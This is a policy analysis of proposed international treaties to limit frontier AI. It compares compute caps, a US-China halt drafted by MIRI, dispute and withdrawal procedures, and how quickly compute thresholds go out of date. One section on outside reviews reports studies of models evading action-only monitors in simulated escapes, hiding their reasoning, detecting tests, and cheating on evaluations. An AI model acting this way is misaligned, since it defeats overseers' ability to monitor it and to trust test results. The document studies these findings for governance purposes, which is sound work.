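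The treaty would have to specify what happens when an audit is inconclusive. The researcher Luca Righetti assumes that officials will have to show that a model is dangerous. He suggests designing tests that would persuade them, such as a randomised trial of whether a model helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead require developers to show that their models are safe. Because evaluations cannot yet certify safety, their rule would halt work on almost every model above the threshold, turning the conditional treaty into a cap. Under Righetti's rule, training would continue during a trial that might take months. The better compromise is probably to name the decisive tests in advance and pause training for a fixed period if the results are unclear.

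The institutes may also disagree with one another. If any one of them could order a pause, rivals could hold up each other's models. If all had to agree, a developer's home institute could protect it by refusing. Foreign regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before the American one did, which is a good argument for letting a majority overrule the home institute. However, those regulators could keep the aircraft out of their own airspace. Only the home government can stop a training run on its territory, so a foreign majority would still need its cooperation.

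Membership of the network is also a problem. As of early 2025, China had no official national safety institute, though five Chinese institutions together did similar work.

### A halt led by Washington and Beijing

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, go much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025). Its fifteen articles would halt progress towards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks), possibly for decades. The drafters think AI companies are not on track to make such systems safe, and argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt.

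The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site and could use only techniques on an approved list. It would also restrict research into better training methods and more efficient chips, because either would let developers do more with less hardware.

To make the caps enforceable, the draft requires parties to put every sizeable group of AI chips in a declared and monitored facility. The limit is the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The drafters assume that 16 such chips can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second in training. The time to reach each threshold is then

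10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 625,000 seconds, or about a week

10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 62.5 million seconds, or about two years.

A group small enough to escape monitoring could therefore reach the lower threshold quickly but would need two years for a banned run.

The timetable for finding all these chips is inconsistent. Article V gives each party 120 days to locate and consolidate every group above the limit, but according to an appendix, the search for the smallest groups is expected to last into the second year. If that forecast is right, most parties with many chips would miss the deadline and break the agreement.

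### Who would govern the halt

The agreement would create a coalition open to as many countries as possible, but its Executive Council would start with only the United States and China and could admit other members. The Council would set policy, adopt the budget and approve inspections, all by consensus. The articles do not cover how states accede or when the agreement enters into force, so by default one parliament that is slow to ratify could delay the halt.

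Taiwan needs special treatment because it makes most of the world's AI chips but few governments recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues point out that it already accepts IAEA inspections under an arrangement with the agency and the United States, although it is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, check how they are used and classify research day to day. Its Director-General, whom the Council would appoint for four years, could change a compute threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it, and either Council member could veto it. This procedure is far quicker than ICAO's.

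The Council could also amend the agreement. It would have to send its proposals to all parties, but an amendment would take effect once the Council's members agreed. Two governments could therefore change every other party's duties without its consent. A country that objected could withdraw, but it would first have to give up its large chip clusters. In return for having less power, the other parties would not have to contribute to the regular budget, which only Council members would fund.

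MIRI also has a more conventional version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two MIRI leaders. This version gives every party a vote in a Conference, which elects ten of the Council's fifteen members. The permanent members of the UN Security Council hold the other five seats. Most Council decisions need only a majority. An amendment needs every party's acceptance, but one that the Council recommends passes unless a party objects within 90 days.

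Under the first text, neither the United States nor China can have an unwelcome decision imposed on it, so both are more likely to join but much harder to discipline. Under the second, other countries could outvote the two together, so both are less likely to join.

### What the drafters took from the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is an attractive model for an AI treaty because it has 193 parties and sends international inspectors into private factories. Its agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, has a conference of all parties, an executive council and a technical secretariat. The draft treaty on the website copies all three bodies, while the draft by Scher and colleagues leaves out the conference.

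Both versions take their dispute procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention and speed it up. Parties to the Convention must answer a request for clarification within ten days. Under the AI drafts, a government accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. A dissatisfied complainant can ask the Council to help resolve the matter or to order a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The host must admit the inspectors within 24 hours, and each country can face up to twenty such inspections a year.

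The US-China draft by Scher and colleagues weakens the most important part of this mechanism. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. The draft requires the consent of every Council member, so China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory. The website version is better because it requires only a majority. Even under the Convention's stronger rule, no party requested a challenge inspection in the first 25 years, perhaps because governments feared a public quarrel or an inspection in return.

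If the Council finds a violation, it may:

- require more monitoring or restrict the country's AI activities
- require it to give up AI hardware
- call for sanctions
- recommend "Protective Actions", which can include the use of force.

The second of these powers is unusually strong. The chemical weapons bodies can suspend a state's privileges, recommend collective measures and refer grave cases to the UN, but they cannot confiscate a country's factories. The consensus rule applies here too, so the Council could not find the United States or China in breach without the accused state's own vote, although it could order Brazil to surrender its chips. The draft creates no court to hear appeals.

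### When a party may use force

Article XII lets any party act alone, without the Council's prior approval, if it has credible evidence that a state or group is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement. That party may sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb a data centre, even if the target has not joined the agreement.

The article sets limits on this power. Force must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and except in emergencies it should follow milder steps such as sanctions. The attacker must publicly explain what it is targeting and when it will stop, and it may not annex territory or change the other country's government. The Council reviews each action afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding that its own attack was unjustified.

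Scher and colleagues defend the article by saying that states already do such things, citing the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025. They think explicit limits are better than an unspoken threat. That is a fair argument for writing down the limits, but it does not make the attacks lawful. The UN Charter permits self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run is not an armed attack. Two countries also cannot sign away the rights of a third that never joined.

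The threat of a military strike would mainly deter weaker states. If China openly broke the agreement, an American strike on its data centres could start a war between nuclear powers, and both governments would know it. Between the United States and China, the two parties that matter most, the agreement would rest on each one's fear of setting off a race.

### Denying chips to outsiders

Non-parties would need special permission to buy AI chips or the machines that make them, and the technical body would normally refuse it. Parties could normally sell finished AI chips to each other, with tracking. The Council would have to approve sales of manufacturing equipment even between parties, because a country might join, build factories and then leave.

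The embargo seems feasible because few companies make the essential parts. Nvidia designs most AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Two Korean companies and one American company make most of the memory that AI chips need. Existing chips wear out or become obsolete, so an outsider's stock would gradually lose its value.

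The draft goes further than this purpose requires. It also controls sales of ordinary chips to non-parties. The technical body would have to authorise each sale of chips made with 28-nanometre or newer technology, many of which go into phones and cars. That would give non-parties a strong reason to join, but it would also look like economic coercion by the countries that already lead in AI.

In a reply to critics, the MIRI Technical Governance Team adds import bans on AI services from non-parties and some rewards for members. Poorer members would receive technical help and share the costs with richer ones, and members could use the coalition's computers for beneficial applications. Non-parties that rented computers inside the coalition would still face monitoring. These measures would probably bring in most countries, because a coalition starting with the United States and China would be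 large enough to make exclusion expensive.

### Could middle powers act first?

Some advocates of a halt want middle powers, such as the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan, Britain and Canada, to form the first coalition. Its members would stop dangerous development at home and then use their chip industries, markets and researchers to press the two leading powers, the United States and China, to join. The coalition could start without Washington, which opposes centralised control, and other countries would have a say in the treaty's text.

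Chips give the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea their strongest leverage. If all three cut off supply, neither superpower could quickly replace their machines, factories and memory. They would have to act together, because if only the Netherlands stopped selling new machines, Taiwan could keep making chips on the ones it already has.

But an embargo on new chips would leave existing ones running. Scher and colleagues estimate that 100,000 H100 chips can perform 10²⁴ training operations in about 10,000 seconds. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about twelve days. American companies already have clusters of that size and could keep training on them for years. China would also speed up its efforts to build its own supply chain.

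The suppliers are also vulnerable to American pressure. ASML's machines contain American parts, which has helped Washington influence where they go. Taiwan relies on American weapons, and South Korea hosts American troops. A Taiwanese government would be very unlikely to endanger its defence against China to enforce an AI treaty on the United States.

Market bans offer less leverage. A developer that lost its customers in Europe and Japan would have less money for its next model, but a government that expected a decisive military advantage could fund that model instead. The countries imposing the ban would also lose access to the best models. As in the earlier participation model, a coalition that begins with a few members can impose only a modest penalty.

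Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and believe that a few hundred people are critical. Many researchers in American laboratories grew up in other countries, so middle powers could forbid their citizens to work on frontier AI. The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes that coalition members threaten offenders with arrest, even if they move abroad, and offer former AI developers paid jobs in safer research. But a researcher settled in California could ignore the threat, and the United States could offer citizenship to the people it most wanted.

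Middle powers probably cannot stop either superpower, but they could slow both, raise both countries' costs, and attach conditions to their own help. A US-China agreement would need Dutch, Korean and Taiwanese companies to enforce its embargo, yet the MIRI draft gives their governments no vote at the start. Those governments could reasonably refuse to cooperate until they had seats on the Council.

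### How a halt would end

A country deciding whether to sign would want to know when the limits might end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, July 2026) examines how earlier treaties handled this, covering the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), the Washington Naval Treaty, the NPT, the nuclear weapons ban, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris Agreement and the ozone treaties. None of them sets criteria for deciding that the treaty has achieved its purpose and should end. They mostly provide for a state that wants to leave early.

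Several of these treaties let a party withdraw if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. In practice, each state decides for itself which events are extraordinary. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, citing threats from terrorists and rogue states. North Korea announced its departure from the NPT in 2003, but many parties still do not accept its withdrawal as valid.

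Finke considers which conditions could trigger a relaxation of an AI compute cap and grades each by four standards. These are accuracy (whether the condition tracks the real danger), verifiability (whether everyone can tell when it has been met), how much freedom it leaves to governments, and whether similar clauses have worked before.

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
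|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No harmful incidents involving AI | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| No condition at all | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Expiry on a set date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after an extraordinary event | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Conditions to be agreed later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

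Progress in safety is the only condition that scores high on accuracy, but it is hard to turn into a legal test. Finke describes an experiment in which testers attacked an AI system's safeguards for about 3,000 hours without any of them defeating the safeguards on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that had accepted the first result would have relaxed its limits too early. If a treaty instead relied on the absence of incidents, anyone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident.

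Finke therefore recommends leaving the conditions for relaxing the cap until later. The cap would apply at once for five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions. These would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Waiting is more honest than inventing a precise test today, but the deadline favours whoever wants the limits to end, because a government eager to resume training could reject every proposal and then refuse the extension.

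The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues could instead last too long. It has no end date, and relaxing it requires the Council's consensus, so one superpower could keep the limits in force after everyone else thought them unnecessary. Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions for ending the halt, including a record of solving safety problems over several years and expert consensus, but leave the details to world leaders.

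### Four months or twelve

The drafters also disagree about how much notice a state should give before withdrawing. Finke recommends four months, based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date took about four months, so a longer notice period might prevent members from responding before the outsider overtook them. Four months would be fairly short by international standards, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study.

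Even four months may be too long in this scenario, because a member would have to detect the construction and give notice on its first day. The argument also assumes that the members can neither predict nor prevent such a build-up. If they controlled the chip supply, as MIRI proposes, they would usually have more time. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

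Scher and colleagues require twelve months' notice because they worry more about the state that leaves. During that year it must destroy its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or hand them over, and afterwards it remains a possible target of Protective Actions. A small country might comply, but a superpower that was leaving because it thought its survival was at stake almost certainly would not. The other members would have no safe way to make it comply, though they would still be better off with a year's warning than with four months.

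The drafts compare as follows:

| Draft | Membership | Rule-maker | Dispute body | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap, Miotti | Any state | Parties review the cap yearly; a future agency would adjust it | None; parties negotiate | Withdrawal clause; agency may lift the cap if it has compelling evidence of safety |
| Conditional treaty, Scholefield and colleagues | States working through a network of safety institutes | Treaty sets a compute threshold; institutes judge the risks | Institutes decide on a pause | A pause depends on the institutes' findings |
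| US-China draft, Scher and colleagues | United States and China first, then as many states as possible | Technical body, subject to either Council member's veto | Council, by consensus | No end date; 12 months' notice and loss of large chip clusters |
| Website draft, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Any state | Secretariat, with approval by a majority of the 15-seat Council | Council, by majority | No end date; 12 months' notice and loss of large chip clusters |

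### Objections to a halt

Critics of a halt fear that it would concentrate power. Governments would track chips, question researchers and decide which research was legal, and an authoritarian ruler could abuse these powers. Scher and colleagues concede the risk but think the present course is worse, because fewer than ten people could control the first superintelligence and might gain unrivalled power from it. They propose narrow legal powers, transparency and multilateral controls as safeguards. Their answer is reasonable where company executives are concerned, but it does not address the power that their own draft gives Washington and Beijing over everyone else.

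The hardest technical objection is that a party could violate the treaty secretly. The drafters think inspectors could find data centres with 10,000 or more H100 chips fairly easily, but they are unsure about centres with 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. They also estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. At the drafters' assumed speed, a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would cross the limit of 10²⁴ operations in about twelve days but would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶. A small cluster could therefore break the limit long before it could train a frontier model, unless its training methods improved.

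The draft relies on whistleblowers to report what satellites and electricity records miss. It would protect them from retaliation and offer them and their families asylum. This could work well for a project with hundreds of staff, some of whom might also fear superintelligence, but it would be much less reliable for a small team inside an army or an intelligence service.

A halt would also deprive the world of the benefits of better AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, and would keep existing models running and allow exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Whether the remaining loss is worth accepting depends mostly on how likely a catastrophe seems. A government that accepts their figure of 10% should be willing to give up a great deal of growth, while one that believes the risk is a thousand times smaller should not.

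The promise to leave existing models alone has also become harder to keep. The drafters made it when models seemed unable to advance AI research much by themselves, and warned that more capable ones would require controls on use as well as training. By late 2026, AI was doing a growing share of the leading laboratories' research. A halt that began now would probably require monitoring how people use existing models, which is more intrusive than counting chips.

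Finally, the leading states may refuse to join. Scher and colleagues admit that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to accept their agreement, and expect that to change if leaders come to understand the danger. That may happen, but no treaty clause can bring it about. Their more practical reply is to begin with smaller steps. The two governments could open secure channels between their AI officials, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems, and notify each other before large training runs. They could do this without believing that superintelligence would kill everyone, and each would learn whether the other's declarations were true before either had to stop training.

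## Fitting treaty procedures to technical safety rules

Even an agreement that only requires notice of large training runs must define a large run, and the EU has already written a definition. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the European Commission presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can try to show that its model poses no such risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it is just as capable.

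In July 2025, the Commission published a Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, that explains how developers can meet the Act's duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the Code has an accepted way to show that it complies. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

| Subject | What the EU rules fix | What they leave to judgement |
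|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁵ training operations | Whether a smaller model is just as capable |
| Incidents | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Whether the model led to the harm |
| Tests | Four risks to examine: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation | Which tests to use and how hard to push the model |
| Release | The developer must set its risk limits in advance | How much risk is acceptable |

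A treaty annex could copy the threshold, the deadlines and the list of risks almost unchanged. The risk limits are much harder to copy because each developer writes its own. Two companies could get the same score on the same test, make opposite decisions about release, and both comply with the Code.

Even the number of operations is open to some dispute. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, some of the computing used to generate synthetic training data counts toward the total, and estimates may be off by up to 30%. A developer could therefore report 8 × 10²⁴ operations without breaking the reporting rules, even if it had used 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold.

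### What the AI institutes have tested together

In November 2024, nine governments and the European Commission launched an international network of AI safety institutes, partly to make their tests comparable. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The founding members included the United States and the United Kingdom but not China.

In the first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download, so no company had to open its systems to foreign testers. Later exercises covered performance in different languages and the behaviour of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The 2025 agent exercise dealt with leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. Participants were mainly interested in testing methods, including how much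 results depend on settings such as the number of attempts a model gets.

An annex would need this kind of work, because a score means little unless everyone obtains it the same way. Test settings are precise enough to write down. The exercises were not meant to establish what score makes a model too dangerous to release, and more testing alone cannot establish it.

Some Chinese and Western experts already agree that frontier AI should be defined by what models can do. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China, defines it this way and sets no compute threshold. The report's project leaders come from Beijing and Cambridge. It also examines how ready 24 countries are to govern frontier AI. Fewer than 30% have fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, so many parties to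 an agreement would have to set up the offices needed to carry out its annex.

### How quickly a compute threshold goes out of date

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models that had taken different tests on one scale of capability, and estimated that efficiency, measured by the computing needed for a given ability, improves about sixfold a year. If a capability needs *C* operations today and efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years it needs

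*C* ÷ *g*ᵗ

operations. A capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today would therefore need

10²⁶ ÷ 6 ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year

10²⁶ ÷ 36 ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two years.

It would drop below the European threshold after about 15 months. Earlier research estimated the improvement at closer to threefold a year, which would give the drafters about 25 months.

The rate may also be rising. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the research group's capability index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled again since October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. These figures cover all progress, including gains from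 larger training runs. But if efficiency alone improved at twice the sixfold rate, which compounds to 36-fold a year, the same capability would fall below 10²⁵ operations in under eight months.

California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations already misses some of the best models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic co-founder and chief science officer Kaplan (2026) disclosed that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models below that level, including some that advanced the frontier. Another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said that relying on 10²⁶ alone had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers, although it expects this to cover more of its own models than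 of most rivals'. If progress continues at sixfold a year, that tenfold cut makes up for only fifteen months of it.

As more developers become able to afford large training runs, regulators also face pressure to raise the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have exceeded 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes from its own projections that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. Raising it, however, conflicts with the need to lower it as training becomes more efficient. Kumar and Manning consider a threshold that moves with the largest training run to date and covers every model within a factor of ten of it. This would capture a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year, but a developer efficient enough to match the leader's abilities with a twentieth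 of its computing would escape the rule.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) sensibly recommends using compute only as a first filter, which regulators update and combine with other measures. A low threshold is tolerable if developers that cross it only have to send a short notification and run a few standard tests.

### Could a better number replace compute?

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Loss falls with better methods as well as with more compute, which makes it an attractive replacement for a compute threshold.

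Kaplan replied by publishing Anthropic's figures and explaining why loss is not enough. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers train a model to solve problems and carry out tasks, and this can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports the comparison with an internal version of Epoch AI's capability index:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
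|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was much more capable. Kaplan also warns that developers would learn to manipulate the figure, and that a limit on pretraining might push them towards more reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to chase rewards in unwanted ways. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that scores are also hard to compare because developers divide text into units differently and use different data. A treaty body would have to prescribe a common text and scoring method, and keep the text secret so that nobody could train on it.

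Kaplan would combine tests of finished models with direct tests of whether they can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, resident outside auditors, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build its successor. This combination is better than any single number, but it gives two governments more to disagree about. An annex could reduce the problem by letting a bad result on any one of a few measures start a review, so that a state could not offset it with a good result on another.

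### How fast treaties change their technical rules

Existing treaties differ greatly in how long their parties need to correct a number. The last column of the table below shows how far the computing needed for a fixed capability would fall during that time, at Ho and colleagues' sixfold rate.

| Procedure | Period covered | Time | Fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU change to the AI Act's threshold | Commission's decision to end of the objection period | 3 to 6 months | 1.6 to 2.4 times |
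| Montreal Protocol adjustment of 2007 | Adoption to entry into force | 8 months | 3.3 times |
| EEA decision, typical | EU adoption to incorporation, estimated from the backlog | about 10 months | 4.5 times |
| Ship safety rule | Adoption to entry into force, usual legal minimum | 18 months | 15 times |
| ICAO standard | Proposal to application | over 30 months | at least 88 times |
| WTO fisheries agreement | Adoption to entry into force | 39 months | about 340 times |
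| EEA aviation safety regulation | EU adoption to entry into force | 5 years | about 7,800 times |
| WTO medicines amendment | Adoption to entry into force | 11 years | Too long to extrapolate |

These periods are not directly comparable. ICAO's thirty months include writing the standard, and the wait after adoption is only about eight months. The EEA figures measure how long three countries take to accept a rule that the EU has already written. The largest factors also assume that a sixfold improvement could continue for years, and nobody knows whether it could. Still, a three-year procedure would be far too slow for a compute threshold under any of the published estimates.

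The WTO is slow to amend its agreements because two thirds of its members must formally accept an amendment. In December 2005, members adopted the medicines amendment, which lets countries make cheap drugs for export to poor ones. It took effect in January 2017, and the delay was bearable only because a waiver had allowed such exports since 2003.

Shipping had the same problem under the 1960 version of the Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea. Two thirds of the parties had to accept each amendment, and none of those adopted between 1966 and 1973 took effect. The 1974 version introduced tacit acceptance, which treats silence as consent, much as ICAO does. A technical amendment takes effect on a set date unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties that together have at least half of the world's merchant shipping by tonnage. The International Maritime Organization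 used this procedure to bring a new security code for ships and ports into force within nineteen months of adopting it in December 2002.

Adapting the tonnage rule to AI might give the United States a veto. Drafters could let parties with half of the world's advanced computing power block a change, so that no rule could take effect if the states with most at stake all opposed it. However, the United States might hold half of that computing power by itself.

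Montreal Protocol adjustments are the best precedent for numerical limits. The parties can change the size and timing of cuts in chemicals that the Protocol already controls. They try to reach consensus, and if they fail they can decide by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. An adjustment takes effect six months after the UN formally notifies the parties. It binds every party that has accepted the controls being adjusted, and none can opt out. Adding a new chemical requires an ordinary amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Governments seem willing to accept majority decisions on the size of cuts once they have agreed which chemicals to control.

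For frontier AI, the parties could use such adjustments to change a compute threshold or the number of attempts in a test. They could add new categories of dangerous ability by tacit acceptance, and wholly new duties, such as a cap on training, by protocol. With a meeting every six months and three months for objections, the threshold would lag at most nine months behind any change the parties were willing to make. At the sixfold rate, it would be off by a factor of less than four. Shipowners and airlines need long notice because they have to refit equipment, but a developer can usually run a new test within weeks.

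Domestic law can prevent a fast treaty procedure from working. In 2006, a US federal appeals court ruled in *NRDC v. EPA* that later decisions of the Montreal Protocol's parties on exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide were not law that American courts could enforce. The judges doubted that Congress could hand lawmaking power to an international body. Congress had avoided part of the problem for the Protocol's phase-out schedules by telling the Environmental Protection Agency in advance to speed up its own schedule if the Protocol's became stricter. An AI treaty would need a similar instruction in each party's law, or every adjustment would have to wait for a legislature to approve it.

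### What outside reviewers could establish

Up-to-date rules are of little use if nobody can tell whether a developer has followed them. Two organisations, one American and one British, have recently had unusually good access to frontier models, and their results give some idea of what treaty inspectors could prove.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined for METR whether misaligned Claude models (those pursuing aims their developer did not intend) might cause a catastrophe. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing.

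Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on the company's safeguards and training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk. Access to the unpublished version still mattered because examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public suggested that its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence implied.

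METR had more access for a later review of whether AI was automating Anthropic's research. Anthropic gave METR internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and let it interview researchers, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The company and its reviewer saw much of the same evidence but differed over a threshold that the company had written. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists an updated version of its threshold for automated research. A treaty party should not be able to change a threshold while others are checking whether its developer has crossed it.

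More access did not let the public check the result. McCandlish conceded that Anthropic's many redactions made METR's work harder to verify, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster. That concern is reasonable, and it would be greater with foreign inspectors. A treaty body could respond by letting a second team see the unredacted evidence, so that the result would at least not depend on one group of reviewers.

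The evidence from monitoring models is getting worse, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which draws on pre-release tests. Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and they are better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals when asked to. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent ones more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. No other method can yet fully replace reading the reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than they had expected.

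Reading the reasoning can also mislead the monitor. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports a simulation in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of violations by an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra. The newer model missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. Models from the same family may miss the same problems. OpenAI had temporarily asked the British testers to use only its own models to process the full reasoning, which the institute said made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. A treaty should let inspectors use their own tools, because a developer that chooses the tools can weaken an inspection without refusing it.

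A model may also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. Exame reports an OpenAI study in which six models wrote down this suspicion in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of sampled episodes from real use. Tests can also overstate dangerous abilities. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes cheating in every capability evaluation the institute ran. A model that completes a hard task by exploiting a flaw in the test may seem to have an ability it lacks.

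The two organisations could show that particular safeguards failed and particular arguments were weak, but not that a model was safe. Treaty duties should therefore be ones that an inspector can show were breached, for example by using an untested monitor or releasing a model before the agreed tests. A duty never to release an unsafe model would sound stronger but be nearly impossible to enforce until after a disaster.

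### A disagreement over one test

Honest evaluators can disagree by a wide margin. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could complete software tasks that take a human programmer twelve hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few remained that could establish an upper limit on its ability. If a treaty had set a threshold at 24 hours, the estimate would have been consistent with the model falling on either side of it.

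Suppose a treaty annex contains 100 hacking tasks, and a developer whose model can complete 50 or more may not release it until inspectors have approved its safeguards. The home state's institute tests a model, finds that it completes 44, and clears it. Another party's institute gets access under the treaty's testing scheme and finds that it completes 57. The developer plans to publish the weights in thirty days, and after that nobody could recall them.

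The two institutes soon find part of the explanation. The foreign testers gave the model three attempts at each task, and the home institute gave it one. In six of the foreign testers' 57 successes, the model exploited a flaw in the test instead of breaking into the target. Excluding those six leaves 51, still just above the threshold. The annex doesn't specify how many attempts to allow or how to treat cheating.

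Chance matters too. If the tasks are a random sample of the hacking jobs that worry the parties, a score near 50 out of 100 has a 95% margin of error of about

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.10,

or ten points either way. All three figures, 44, 51 and 57, are consistent with a true success rate of 50%. The two governments are arguing partly about the facts, partly about the meaning of the annex, and partly about who should bear the risk of a mistake.

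An ICAO-type council would first decide whether it had the power to hear the case. That question took 32 months to settle in Qatar's dispute with its neighbours, including an appeal, and the MH17 case took 39 months to reach a decision on the merits. The council could commission an outside inquiry, but the council's own members would be diplomats from dozens of countries, and the home state would be very unlikely to give them recordings of its best model breaking into computer networks. If the complaining state won, an appeal would probably suspend the decision. Drafters could borrow a better rule from Article 86 of the Chicago Convention, under which a finding on whether an international airline is complying with the Convention normally stays in force during an appeal. The same rule could apply to a finding about a particular developer.

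A WTO-type panel would be more expert and more independent. The WTO also has a faster track for urgent cases, in which consultations last up to 20 days and the panel aims to report within three months, though setting up the panel takes additional weeks. Expecting a ruling within half a year would be optimistic, since recent panels have often taken about two years. The complaining state would have to prove that the model crossed the threshold, and the home state would hold most of the evidence.

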